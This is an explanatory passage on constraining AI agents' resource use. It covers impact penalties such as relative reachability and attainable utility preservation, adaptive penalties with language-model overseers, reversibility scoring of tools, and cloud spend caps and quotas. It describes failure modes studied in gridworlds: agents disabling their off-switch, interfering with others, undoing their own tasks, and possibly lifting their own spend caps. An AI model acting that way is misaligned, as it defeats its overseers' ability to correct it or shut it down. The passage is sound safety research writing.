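Changing a price can also disrupt plans that relied on the old one. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replayed past transactions under the new charges. Most were unaffected, and raising the gas limit fixed most of the problems. A few smart contracts could still fail, typically because their code contained fixed gas amounts. An operator who raises a surcharge halfway through a job could likewise leave an agent unable to finish and waste the credits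 it has already spent.

Operators of agents can change a charge much more easily than Ethereum can, so getting it wrong at first matters less. Ethereum's charge covers the small burden that each entry adds for everyone who runs a node. It is a good model for an agent that fills shared storage or adds to emissions, but it offers little guidance on deleting the only copy of a dataset.

### Refunds for use that doesn't last

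Data stored on Ethereum isn't strictly permanent, because a smart contract can clear a slot that is no longer needed. The network currently refunds up to 4,800 gas for this. The planned refund of 11,616 gas is less than an eighth of the planned charge for filling a slot, so users would have only a modest reason to clear one.

The plan refunds the sender's storage charge in full when a transaction adds nothing lasting to storage. This happens if the transaction fails and the network undoes its changes, or if a program fills a slot and empties it again within the same transaction. The sender still pays for the computation, which the nodes can't undo.

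An operator could treat an agent's reservations and temporary files the same way, setting the surcharge aside when the agent starts and returning it if the agent has undone the effect by the end of the job. The agent would have a reason to clean up after itself, and the operator wouldn't have to predict at the start which changes would last.

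## Penalties for lost options

A surcharge, a cap or a ban covers only what somebody has thought to list. Researchers who train agents by reward have looked for a more general rule, under which an agent loses reward whenever its actions narrow what it can do later. Such an agent would lose reward for deleting the only copy of a dataset, even if nobody had thought to protect it.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. An impact penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed what it can still do:

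total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has brought about, and *s*′ is the baseline state used for comparison. The deviation measure, *d*, measures the difference between the two states, and β (beta) sets how much that difference counts. The penalty guards against the same mistaken instructions that might justify a surcharge, because an agent that has kept its options open can still do the right task once somebody corrects the reward.

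In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues treated the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices and showed that a bad choice of either can give the agent a reason to misbehave.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of things when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Researchers call this interference. For example, an agent that shares a grant with a colleague would avoid a penalty by keeping the colleague from spending any of it.

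The inaction baseline is the state that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since it began. The colleague would have spent the money anyway, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent rewarded for renewing a web address might cancel the renewal straight afterwards.

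Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, in the same step in which it earns the reward, and no further penalty for leaving the vase where it is. The stepwise baseline is still in use, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

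The stepwise baseline gives the agent no credit for cleaning up. The agent has already been penalized for what it used, so it has no reason to put anything back. The inaction baseline does reward cleaning up, much like Ethereum's planned refund for temporary storage, because the penalty stops once the agent has put back what it used. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, want a baseline under which an agent cleans up after itself but doesn't undo its task. None of these three baselines does both.

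### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures from reachability, which describes how easily an agent can get from one state to another:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the expected value of *g*^*n*

Here *n* is the number of steps from state *x* to state *y* when the agent does its best to get there. The reachability discount, *g*, is a number between 0 and 1. With *g* at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If *g* is 1, distance doesn't matter, and every state the agent is sure to reach eventually scores 1.

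The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. An irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1 permanently, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Suppose an agent draws on a fixed grant of credits, and the baseline is the starting state. Spending the first credit brings the full penalty and spending the others adds nothing to it, so an agent whose task requires even one credit would have no reason to save the rest.

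Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is the number of states, and Σ is the sum over every state *x* in *S*. For each state, the formula calculates how much less reachable *x* is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The penalty is the average of these values over all states, so it grows as the agent makes more states less reachable.

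### A stock of *N* units

Krakovna and colleagues didn't apply their measure to a budget, so this example applies their formula to one. Suppose the state is the number of units left, from 0 to *N*, which makes *N* + 1 states. The stock is full, and the agent uses one unit instead of none.

If the unit never comes back, the reachability of a full stock falls from 1 to 0. Every lower level is now a step closer, but gains don't count. The penalty is therefore 1/(*N* + 1). If the unit regrows in *k* steps, the reachability of a full stock falls only to *g*^*k*, so the penalty is (1 − *g*^*k*)/(*N* + 1). For a stock of nine units, this gives:

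| The unit used | Penalty if *g* = 0.99 | Penalty if *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never comes back | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Regrows in 100 steps | 0.063 | 0 |
| Regrows in 10 steps | 0.0096 | 0 |

When *g* is 0.99, the penalty for using the depletable unit is about 10 times the penalty for using one that regrows in 10 steps, but only about 1.6 times the penalty for using one that regrows in 100. When *g* is 1, there is no penalty for renewable use. The penalty depends on how long recovery takes, so nobody has to label a resource as depletable or renewable.

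The result depends heavily on the length of a step. Suppose a token allowance takes 30 days to come back. If a step is a day, the penalty for using an irreplaceable unit is 3.8 times the penalty for using a unit of the allowance. If a step is an hour, recovery takes 720 steps and the two penalties are almost equal. A designer who shortens the step therefore has to raise *g* to keep the same ratio.

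The penalty for using a depletable resource is also the same for the last unit as for the first, because each use makes exactly one stock level unreachable. A scarcity rent instead depends on what the unit could have been used for later. An agent with 25 units and a use for only 20 would still be penalized 1/26 for each one, although their scarcity rent is zero. The penalty would also be no larger for the last credit, which might restore a crashed system, than for any other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. A designer could use such weights to raise the penalty for the last few credits, but would first have to know how valuable those credits were.

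The formula does better with two cases that a spending limit handles badly. One is the only copy of a dataset, which is a stock of one unit. The penalty for deleting it is 1/2, compared with 1/1,000 for spending one credit out of 999. The penalty would also be 1/2 for deleting the only copy of a useless temporary file. The other case is a stock, such as fish, that regrows from any level except zero. With *g* at 1, an agent can take fish without penalty until one is left. Taking the last one makes every level from 1 to *N* unreachable, so with *N* at nine the penalty is 0.9, nine times the penalty for using one unit of a depletable stock of the same size. This gives the agent a strong reason not to destroy the stock but no reason to keep it healthy. A value of *g* below 1 helps, because it also penalizes slower recovery.

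These penalties depend on measuring how long an action takes to undo separately from how long it took to do. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows that if a planner assumes the two are equal and looks *H* blocks of actions ahead, an irreversible outcome can add at most 3*H* blocks to a plan's score, however long the whole task is. The planner may then choose a short route that risks an irreversible outcome over a longer safe one. An agent that made the same assumption would treat a spent credit as recoverable in one step, because spending it took one step.

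### Charging for gains as well as losses

The method that Turner and colleagues proposed, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't supposed to pursue but should remain able to pursue. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i*, with later rewards discounted, if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, so a gain costs as much as a loss of the same size. The agent's total reward is then

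*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty / scale

where *R* is the reward for the task, λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which is everything the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing for a step.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, so the scale is their sum, 20. Spending some grant credits would change these values to 8, 6 and 3, a total change of 3. Leasing a server would change them to 13, 6 and 4, also a total change of 3. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for either action is 0.1. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize the lease.

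Turner and colleagues charge for gains because of shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch an agent off, and it could stop them by disabling the switch. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises what it could achieve on almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. For the same reason, AUP limits how much an agent acquires as well as how much it uses up, which relative reachability in its usual form does not. (Whether a lasting supply deserves a stricter limit than a one-off gain is a separate question.)

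Krakovna and colleagues object that penalizing every change can also discourage desirable ones. An agent that recharges a shared battery receives a penalty for adding energy, just as it did for taking it. A measure that counts only losses seems better for conserving resources, but keeping the agent from accumulating them requires counting gains too. A designer who wants both could weight gains less than losses, although neither group tested this.

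### Tests in small grid worlds

Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few dozen squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. These experiments are old and used far simpler agents than today's, but they show clearly which combinations of baseline and measure go wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, with 50 points for completing the task. They tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever produced the best behaviour. The results therefore show how well a penalty can work when someone who already knows the right behaviour tunes it.

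In one room, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. With the starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or the AUP measure took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. In the vase room described above, most measures led to offsetting under the inaction baseline, and none did under the stepwise baseline. Relative reachability with *g* at 1 avoided offsetting even under the inaction baseline, because moving the vase was reversible and so carried no penalty to offset. In the third room, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest path pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path left it where the agent could still move it. Agents with the unreachability measure took the shortest path under every baseline, because both paths made the starting state unreachable. Agents with either of the other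 measures took the longer path.

Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five rooms, where it had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals at random and changed one design choice at a time.

| Version | Rooms it failed |
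|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | None |
| AUP without a model for planning ahead | Off-switch |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP counting only losses | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. They also found that five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, even though none of the goals involved crates or people. Their explanation is that most goals in a small room depend on the same things, such as being able to move and not being switched off. It is much less clear whether random goals would also protect a research grant.

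A later experiment comes closer to the problem of a fixed stock because the task itself uses something up. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) had an agent collect coins that disappeared once collected. The agent could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes out of its way into positions they could never leave. One version of the agent earned extra reward for staying able to return to the starting state. Collecting the first coin made that return impossible, so the agent lost the extra reward and then trapped as many boxes as an agent that had never had one, two in the smaller room and three in the larger. Another version earned extra reward for staying able to complete a randomly chosen future task, which has the same effect as relative reachability in deterministic environments. It collected both coins in the smaller room without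 trapping a box.

The experiment suggests that a limit on irreversible use has to depend on the amount used. A rule based only on whether the agent has done anything irreversible stops working as soon as the job requires some irreversible use. For an agent with a fixed grant, this happens at the first payment.

### A game with billions of states

The full future-task calculation ran out of memory in the three-coin room. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent ruined about one box per episode. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports tests of AUP in SafeLife, a video game with billions of possible states. Coloured cells grow and die according to fixed rules, and the agent can disturb a fragile pattern just by walking past it. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain cells, and Turner separately measured how much it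 had disturbed the green ones.

Random goals are too hard to learn in a game of this size. Turner instead had a neural network compress what the agent saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the first 1.1 million of its five million training steps preparing the penalty.

In the task with random growth, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In another building task, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less. In the removal task, it avoided only about a quarter of them. A much cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, prevented more damage in the last two tasks, where little changed on its own, but usually left the agent with no reward in the task with random growth.

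### Setting the strength of the penalty

The strength of the penalty, β or λ, is hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it earned 1 point but ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable. The penalty was then λ, so the total reward, 1 − λ, was negative. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm.

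Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the strength adjust itself while the agent works. They keep AUP's sum of differences but replace the values *Q*ᵢ, which are hard to compute, with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. Each overseer scores every available action, and the penalty adds up how far its scores for an action differ from its scores for a safe default. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. After each step, λ changes:

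new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 0 if the action was acceptable and up to 1 if it did harm. α (alpha) is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 10% and η is 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten does harm. Chiefari and colleagues' shadow price works similarly, but it rises when the agent overspends a budget.

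Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over *T* steps is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_safe is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. This holds even if situations arise in the worst possible order. If λ_safe is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, an operator who asks for 5% gets a guarantee of 16% over 100 steps and 6.1% over 1,000.

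The method was tested on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games whose choices are labeled for ethical violations such as stealing or betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. The default was the action with the fewest violations. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
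|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violations were close to the target or below it. The 15% target did not reduce the agent's reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. In a separate test on software repairs, the rate at which the system accepted harmful changes also stayed near or below its target.

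To compare their method with ordinary AUP, Overman and Bayati built a gridworld with eight species that were plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. An agent with λ fixed at 0.2 and one with an adjustable λ did harm in about the same share of steps, 22.5% and 22.9%, but the adjustable agent earned more reward, 70 compared with 62. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjustable agent did less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 compared with 88) and more in winter (55 compared with 19). They consider this the right trade-off, since each winter step put fewer animals at risk.

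The same flexibility is a weakness when the agent can destroy something irreplaceable. A long run of harmless steps lowers λ, so the next irreversible action is penalized less even though it is no less damaging. λ rises only after harm has occurred, which is too late to save a deleted dataset. Overman and Bayati say that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It therefore seems a better fit for mistakes with renewable resources, where a 5% error rate may be tolerable, than for irreversible ones. Nobody appears to have tried it, but an operator could reduce this problem by setting the loss at 1 for a wasted irreplaceable unit and 0.1 for a wasted renewable one. A 5% target would then allow the agent to waste one irreplaceable unit in 20 steps or one renewable unit in two.

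### Scoring each tool by whether its effects can be undone

Language-model agents mostly act through tools, such as commands that book flights or edit files. A designer can estimate whether each tool's effects are reversible without modelling every state the agent might reach. *Learning to Undo* (2025) similarly estimates how reversible each action is, but for simple reinforcement learning agents. It subtracts a penalty of λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ (phi) is the reversibility estimate.

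*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives tool calls a score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, one that the agent can only partly compensate for scores less, and one that "irreversibly consumes" something scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system blocks anything below 0.80, so at full confidence it allows a booking that loses 10% of its value on cancellation but blocks one that loses 30%. The cut-off turns the graded score into a ban, so an agent could not spend even one irreplaceable credit.

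That strictness lowered performance in some tests. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. With the system, average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two that had done best without the system got worse. In retail, five of the six lost reward. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the system prevented.

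Even which actions an agent can undo is open to dispute. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, citing relative reachability as a precedent. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 of the other 73 changed to a class that is harder to reverse. A backup also stops being enough to undo an action once other people build on the result. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the two versions kept that work, as long as the edits didn't overlap.

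An operator can also make actions easier to undo by changing the agent's tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a built-in way to reverse an action does this, whereas a better model or prompt can't. In the stock formula, moving a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it cuts the penalty from 1/2 to (1 − *g*^*k*)/2, where *k* is the number of steps needed to restore the file.

### When doing nothing isn't safe

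Two of the three baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The stepwise baseline compares each of the agent's actions with that crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, an agent that runs a company's nightly backups gets no penalty for skipping one, even if the company permanently loses a day's data, because skipping the backup is the baseline.

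A penalty on its own can also teach an agent to do nothing, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the inaction trap. The paper recommends penalising specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and pairing the penalty with a reward for complying. This is more reliable than a general measure of lost options, but it again requires a list of forbidden actions, which the general measure was meant to replace.

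### Which options count

Relative reachability treats all states as equally worth reaching, and AUP depends on its auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent in a chemical plant that is penalized according to the mass of waste it releases. The agent picks the reaction that produces the least waste, although that waste may be toxic and the larger amount from another reaction harmless. Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because the measure ignores toxicity.

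A penalty on resources can fail in the same way. If none of an agent's auxiliary goals needs the research grant, spending it doesn't change their values, so the agent incurs no penalty. The designer can add a goal that needs the grant, but only after noticing that the grant matters. For resources the designer already knows about, it is simpler to penalize their use directly. An impact penalty can also protect things that nobody listed, but only if they affect one of the listed goals.

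### Effects that arrive later

Many costs arrive well after the action that caused them. Suppose an agent signs up for a free trial that turns into a paid subscription after a month. Signing up changes nothing immediately. When the bill arrives, the money would leave the account even if the agent did nothing in that step, so the stepwise baseline misses the payment.

The usual remedy is to run two simulations in which the agent does nothing further, one after it takes the action and one without the action. The agent is then penalized for the subscription when it signs up, but it has no reason to cancel afterwards, because the future bill has become part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show the same problem with an agent that opens a door on its way to the shops. The agent is penalized at once for the vase that the wind will knock over, and then gains nothing by closing the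 door. They recommend going back to the inaction baseline, which does reward closing the door, and rewarding the finished task enough that the agent won't undo it. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

These simulations can also overstate the harm if they assume the agent does nothing after the action. A jump looks dangerous because the simulation leaves out the landing. Likewise, a plan to rent ten machines and release them an hour later would look like a plan to rent them indefinitely.

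### The cost of computing the penalty

Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other. An agent with three resources of 1,000 units each has about a billion possible combinations of balances, and so about a billion billion pairs, even without counting files, accounts or other people. AUP needs only one set of values per goal, but the agent still has to learn how well it could achieve each goal in a world it may barely know. Overman and Bayati avoid this by getting scores from other models, which took ten or more extra model calls per decision in some of their tests. Those calls use tokens, so a penalty meant to save a cheap resource could cost more than it saves.

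None of this is necessary for a resource with a known balance. The operator can apply the stock formula to the number of units left and the time they take to replenish, then multiply the result by the value of the whole stock. The charge would be about $1 per unit on top of the price for a $500 grant in units of $1, and a small fraction of that for a daily allowance. But this method covers only the resources in the operator's accounts, and it still charges the same for the last dollar as for the first.

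## How cloud quotas treat use that resets and use that accumulates

Companies that rent out computing and AI models already enforce different limits on use that resets and use that accumulates, so an operator doesn't have to build every limit from scratch. Because the companies designed these limits to protect their machines from overload and keep bills predictable, the limits only partly match the distinction between depletable and renewable resources.

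### Rates, holdings and totals

Google Cloud uses three types of quota to share its services fairly and prevent overload. One type, the rate quota, limits use per unit of time, such as 1,000 requests a day. A customer who has used all 1,000 must wait until midnight Pacific Time for another 1,000.

An allocation quota limits how much a customer can hold at once. Suppose the quota is 100 virtual machines (parts of a physical computer that each work like a separate computer) and the customer has 99. A request for ten more fails, and waiting doesn't help. The customer has to delete nine machines first.

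The third type, a concurrent quota, limits how many long operations can run at the same time. Each operation frees its place when it finishes.

An allocation quota counts the machines an agent has reserved, including idle ones, but not how long the agent keeps them. Ten machines at $2 an hour each cost $14,400 over 30 days, but the number counted against the quota stays at ten. Limiting the total cost requires a spend cap, which stops paid use once accumulated spending reaches a set amount.

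A limit's name doesn't always show which type it is. OpenAI lists a limit on batch jobs among its rate limits, but that limit works like an allocation quota. A job's input tokens count toward it from when the customer submits the job until the job is complete.

### The token bucket

Many providers enforce rate quotas with an algorithm called the token bucket. (These tokens are permits to make a request, not the fragments of text that a language model reads.) Each request takes one token from the bucket and fails if the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a fixed rate, and the system discards any that arrive when the bucket is full.

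Amazon Web Services' *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives an example. For one kind of request, which looks up information about a customer's servers, the bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 20 a second. An agent can empty the bucket by sending 100 requests in one second. The agent can then continue at 20 requests a second, or pause for five seconds and send another 100. A burst of 60 requires a pause of only three seconds.

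With a bucket of size *B* that starts full and refills at *r* tokens a second, the most requests an agent can make in *t* seconds is

*B* + *rt*

That is 1,300 in the first minute and 72,100 in the first hour. The size of the bucket matters for short bursts, but over longer periods the total depends almost entirely on the refill rate.

The bucket refills at the same speed however empty it is, whereas a fish stock's regrowth depends on how many fish are left. An agent can't save up more than 100 tokens by holding back, because the bucket is as full after a five-second pause as after a day's. Apart from that small buffer, the algorithm treats unused capacity as lost.

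AWS also has buckets that count the machines a request affects. Customers can launch 1,000 machines at once and then two a second, so an agent that wants 1,500 waits 250 seconds for the last of them. They can terminate 1,000 at once and then 20 a second. Termination is permanent and can also destroy data on the machine. An operator worried about irreversible use would want a stricter limit on terminating machines than on launching them, but AWS's limit is ten times looser once the bucket is empty, probably because a launch takes up AWS's capacity and a termination frees it.

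Snapshots, which are backup copies of disks, get no special protection either. The buckets for creating and deleting them each hold 100 tokens and refill at five a second. An agent with permission to delete snapshots could delete 400 in the first minute without exceeding the quota.

Some providers also limit how fast use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from one million to five million takes four increases of that size, or about an hour. An agent can be well below its rate quota and still have requests refused because its traffic rose too quickly.

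In Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 100,000 output tokens a minute, which still allows 4.32 billion in 30 days. The quota also measures load rather than cost. Anthropic doesn't count input tokens read from a cache, which stores text the model has recently processed. If the limit is two million input tokens a minute and 80% of the input comes from the cache, a customer can send ten million a minute. The eight million cached tokens don't count towards the limit, but the customer still pays a reduced price for them.

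### Warnings and hard stops

Until recently, cloud cost tools typically warned customers about high spending without stopping it. According to *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* (McMullin and Gupta, 2026), many companies built their own safeguards using destructive actions, such as disconnecting their payment method. Google began a private trial of spend caps in April 2026 and opened them to the public in July (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). AWS followed on September 16 with monthly spend limits, which are still available to only a limited number of customers.

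Other providers offer both warnings and stops. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts, after which requests continue, and hard limits, after which they fail. Anthropic caps most customers at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on their tier, and lets them set a lower limit. Microsoft's *Tutorial* describes cost budgets for its cloud, Azure, that only send warnings unless the customer connects them to an automated response. Microsoft also offers token quotas that reject requests.

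| Control | What it counts | When it resets | What happens at the limit | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend cap | Estimated cost of one service in one project | Monthly | New requests fail | Within minutes for AI services |
| AWS spend limit | Pre-tax cost of one project | Monthly | All the project's resources stop | At the limit, with optional steps up to 7 days earlier |
| Azure cost budget | Actual or forecast cost | Monthly, quarterly or yearly | The owner gets a warning | Up to about two days later |
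| Azure token quota | Tokens used | Hourly to yearly | New requests fail | At the next request, with a small overrun possible |
| OpenAI hard limit | Cost for an organisation or project | Monthly | New requests fail | After a short delay |
| Anthropic spend cap | Cost for an organisation | Monthly | New requests fail | On reaching the cap |

Azure's cost budgets can send a warning as much as 49 hours after the spending that triggers it, because cost data typically takes 8 to 24 hours to arrive, Azure checks it every 24 hours, and the email normally follows within an hour. The two looping agents with the $47,000 bill spent about $178 an hour on average, so they could have spent another $8,700 before anyone received a warning. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for the caps on Google's Gemini models. At the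 same rate of spending, the customer would have to pay about $30 for usage during that delay.

A warning also has no effect until somebody reads it. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should stop at the limit unless the customer opts out, because an agent can spend thousands of dollars while its owner sleeps. He acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000. He is probably right about experiments and research agents, but less clearly so about an agent that makes nightly backups, where stopping could do more harm than overspending. AWS recommends its limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable.

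### What the error tells an agent to do

An agent that exceeds an Azure rate limit gets error 429, "Too Many Requests". If it exhausts its token quota, it gets error 403, "Forbidden". The difference is useful because the agent can reasonably wait a moment and retry after a 429, but after a 403 it may have to wait until next month. In that case, it would do better to report the problem or finish some other way.

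Other providers make the two cases harder to tell apart. Anthropic and OpenAI return error 429 both when a customer exceeds a rate limit and when they reach a monthly limit set by the provider. At Anthropic, the response to a temporary rate limit can include the number of seconds to wait, but the response to a spend cap never does. A customer who reaches a lower limit that they set themselves usually gets error 400 instead. An agent programmed to retry after every 429 could keep failing until the first of the next month, unless the developer has it read the more specific code that comes with the error.

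OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* also lists an exhausted balance of prepaid credit. Unlike a monthly limit, which resets if the customer waits, a prepaid balance stays empty until somebody adds money. Of these controls, the prepaid balance comes closest to treating money as a depletable resource.

### What keeps running and what gets deleted

When a Google spend cap takes effect, requests already in progress run to completion and the customer pays for them. Storage and other persistent resources also stay active and continue to cost money, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. OpenAI lets ChatGPT tasks already in progress go slightly over a business customer's limit. An operator who can't afford to spend more than $500 should therefore set the cap somewhat below that amount.

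Google's cap can also stop an agent too early. It counts costs at list price, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap has spent only $800 when the cap takes effect. The cap then blocks all new use of the service, including use that the customer has already paid for under a long-term commitment. Suppose a team pays $300 a month for reserved capacity and reaches the cap after 20 days of a 30-day month. The team still pays the full fee but loses ten days of capacity, worth $100, which it could have used at no extra cost and cannot save for later.

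AWS offers three optional steps before a project reaches its limit. It stops new resources from launching about seven days ahead, pauses idle ones about five days ahead, and stops the most expensive active ones about four days ahead.

The last step can be irreversible. For a virtual machine, AWS saves copies of the disks before terminating the machine, so the owner can start a new one from the copies. But when a customer has reserved capacity for an AI model, AWS can't pause the charge, so it deletes the reservation. If the customer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data), AWS also deletes the model's weights, and the customer has to train it again. If the deletion avoids an $800 charge for four days of reserved capacity but retraining costs $3,000, the customer ends up $2,200 worse off.

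When a project reaches the limit itself, AWS at first only pauses it and keeps its data, but permanently deletes the data if the owner takes no action within 90 days. An operator could lose a dataset this way because nobody was watching a finished project. In both cases, a rule for conserving money, which the principal may be able to replace, can destroy something harder to replace.

### Lifting a cap

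A spend cap protects a budget only if the agent can't remove the cap. Google requires a specific permission to set or lift a cap, and AWS lets only a project's owners manage its limit. An agent that runs with its owner's full access would also have these permissions, so the operator should give it a more restricted account.

People can also weaken a cap by accident. Once somebody lifts a Google cap, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. Suppose a team reaches its $500 cap on the tenth and lifts it to finish a $20 job. The service then has no cap for the rest of the month. Raising the cap to $520 would let the team finish the job with a cap still in place. Moving a project to another billing account also lifts the cap and deletes it.

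### Dividing a budget among agents

Provider limits usually apply to a whole project or organisation. When one agent hands work to others, the operator also needs a rule for dividing the budget. Ye and Tan base theirs on conservation, which means that all the agents together may not consume more than the original budget. For each resource,

Σ *c*ⱼ ≤ *B*

where *c*ⱼ is what agent *j* consumes and *B* is the total. A coordinator therefore can't give its sub-agents more than it has.

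Suppose a coordinator has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10% in reserve. It expects three tasks to need effort in the ratio 3:2:1, so it gives the agents 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the second agent passes part of its work and 12,000 tokens to another agent, it keeps 18,000. The total is still 100,000, however many agents join.

The rule controls what agents receive more strictly than what they use. A system can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. If all three agents in the example overran by 16,000 at once, the total overrun of 48,000 would far exceed the reserve of 10,000. An operator who needs a firm limit on total use should hold back enough tokens for one large call by every agent that can run at the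 same time.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library for building agents, applies the same idea to tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Any resource that is limited for the first agent must also be limited for the second. The library also caps the length of each model response at the number of tokens remaining, which reduces the kind of overrun described above.

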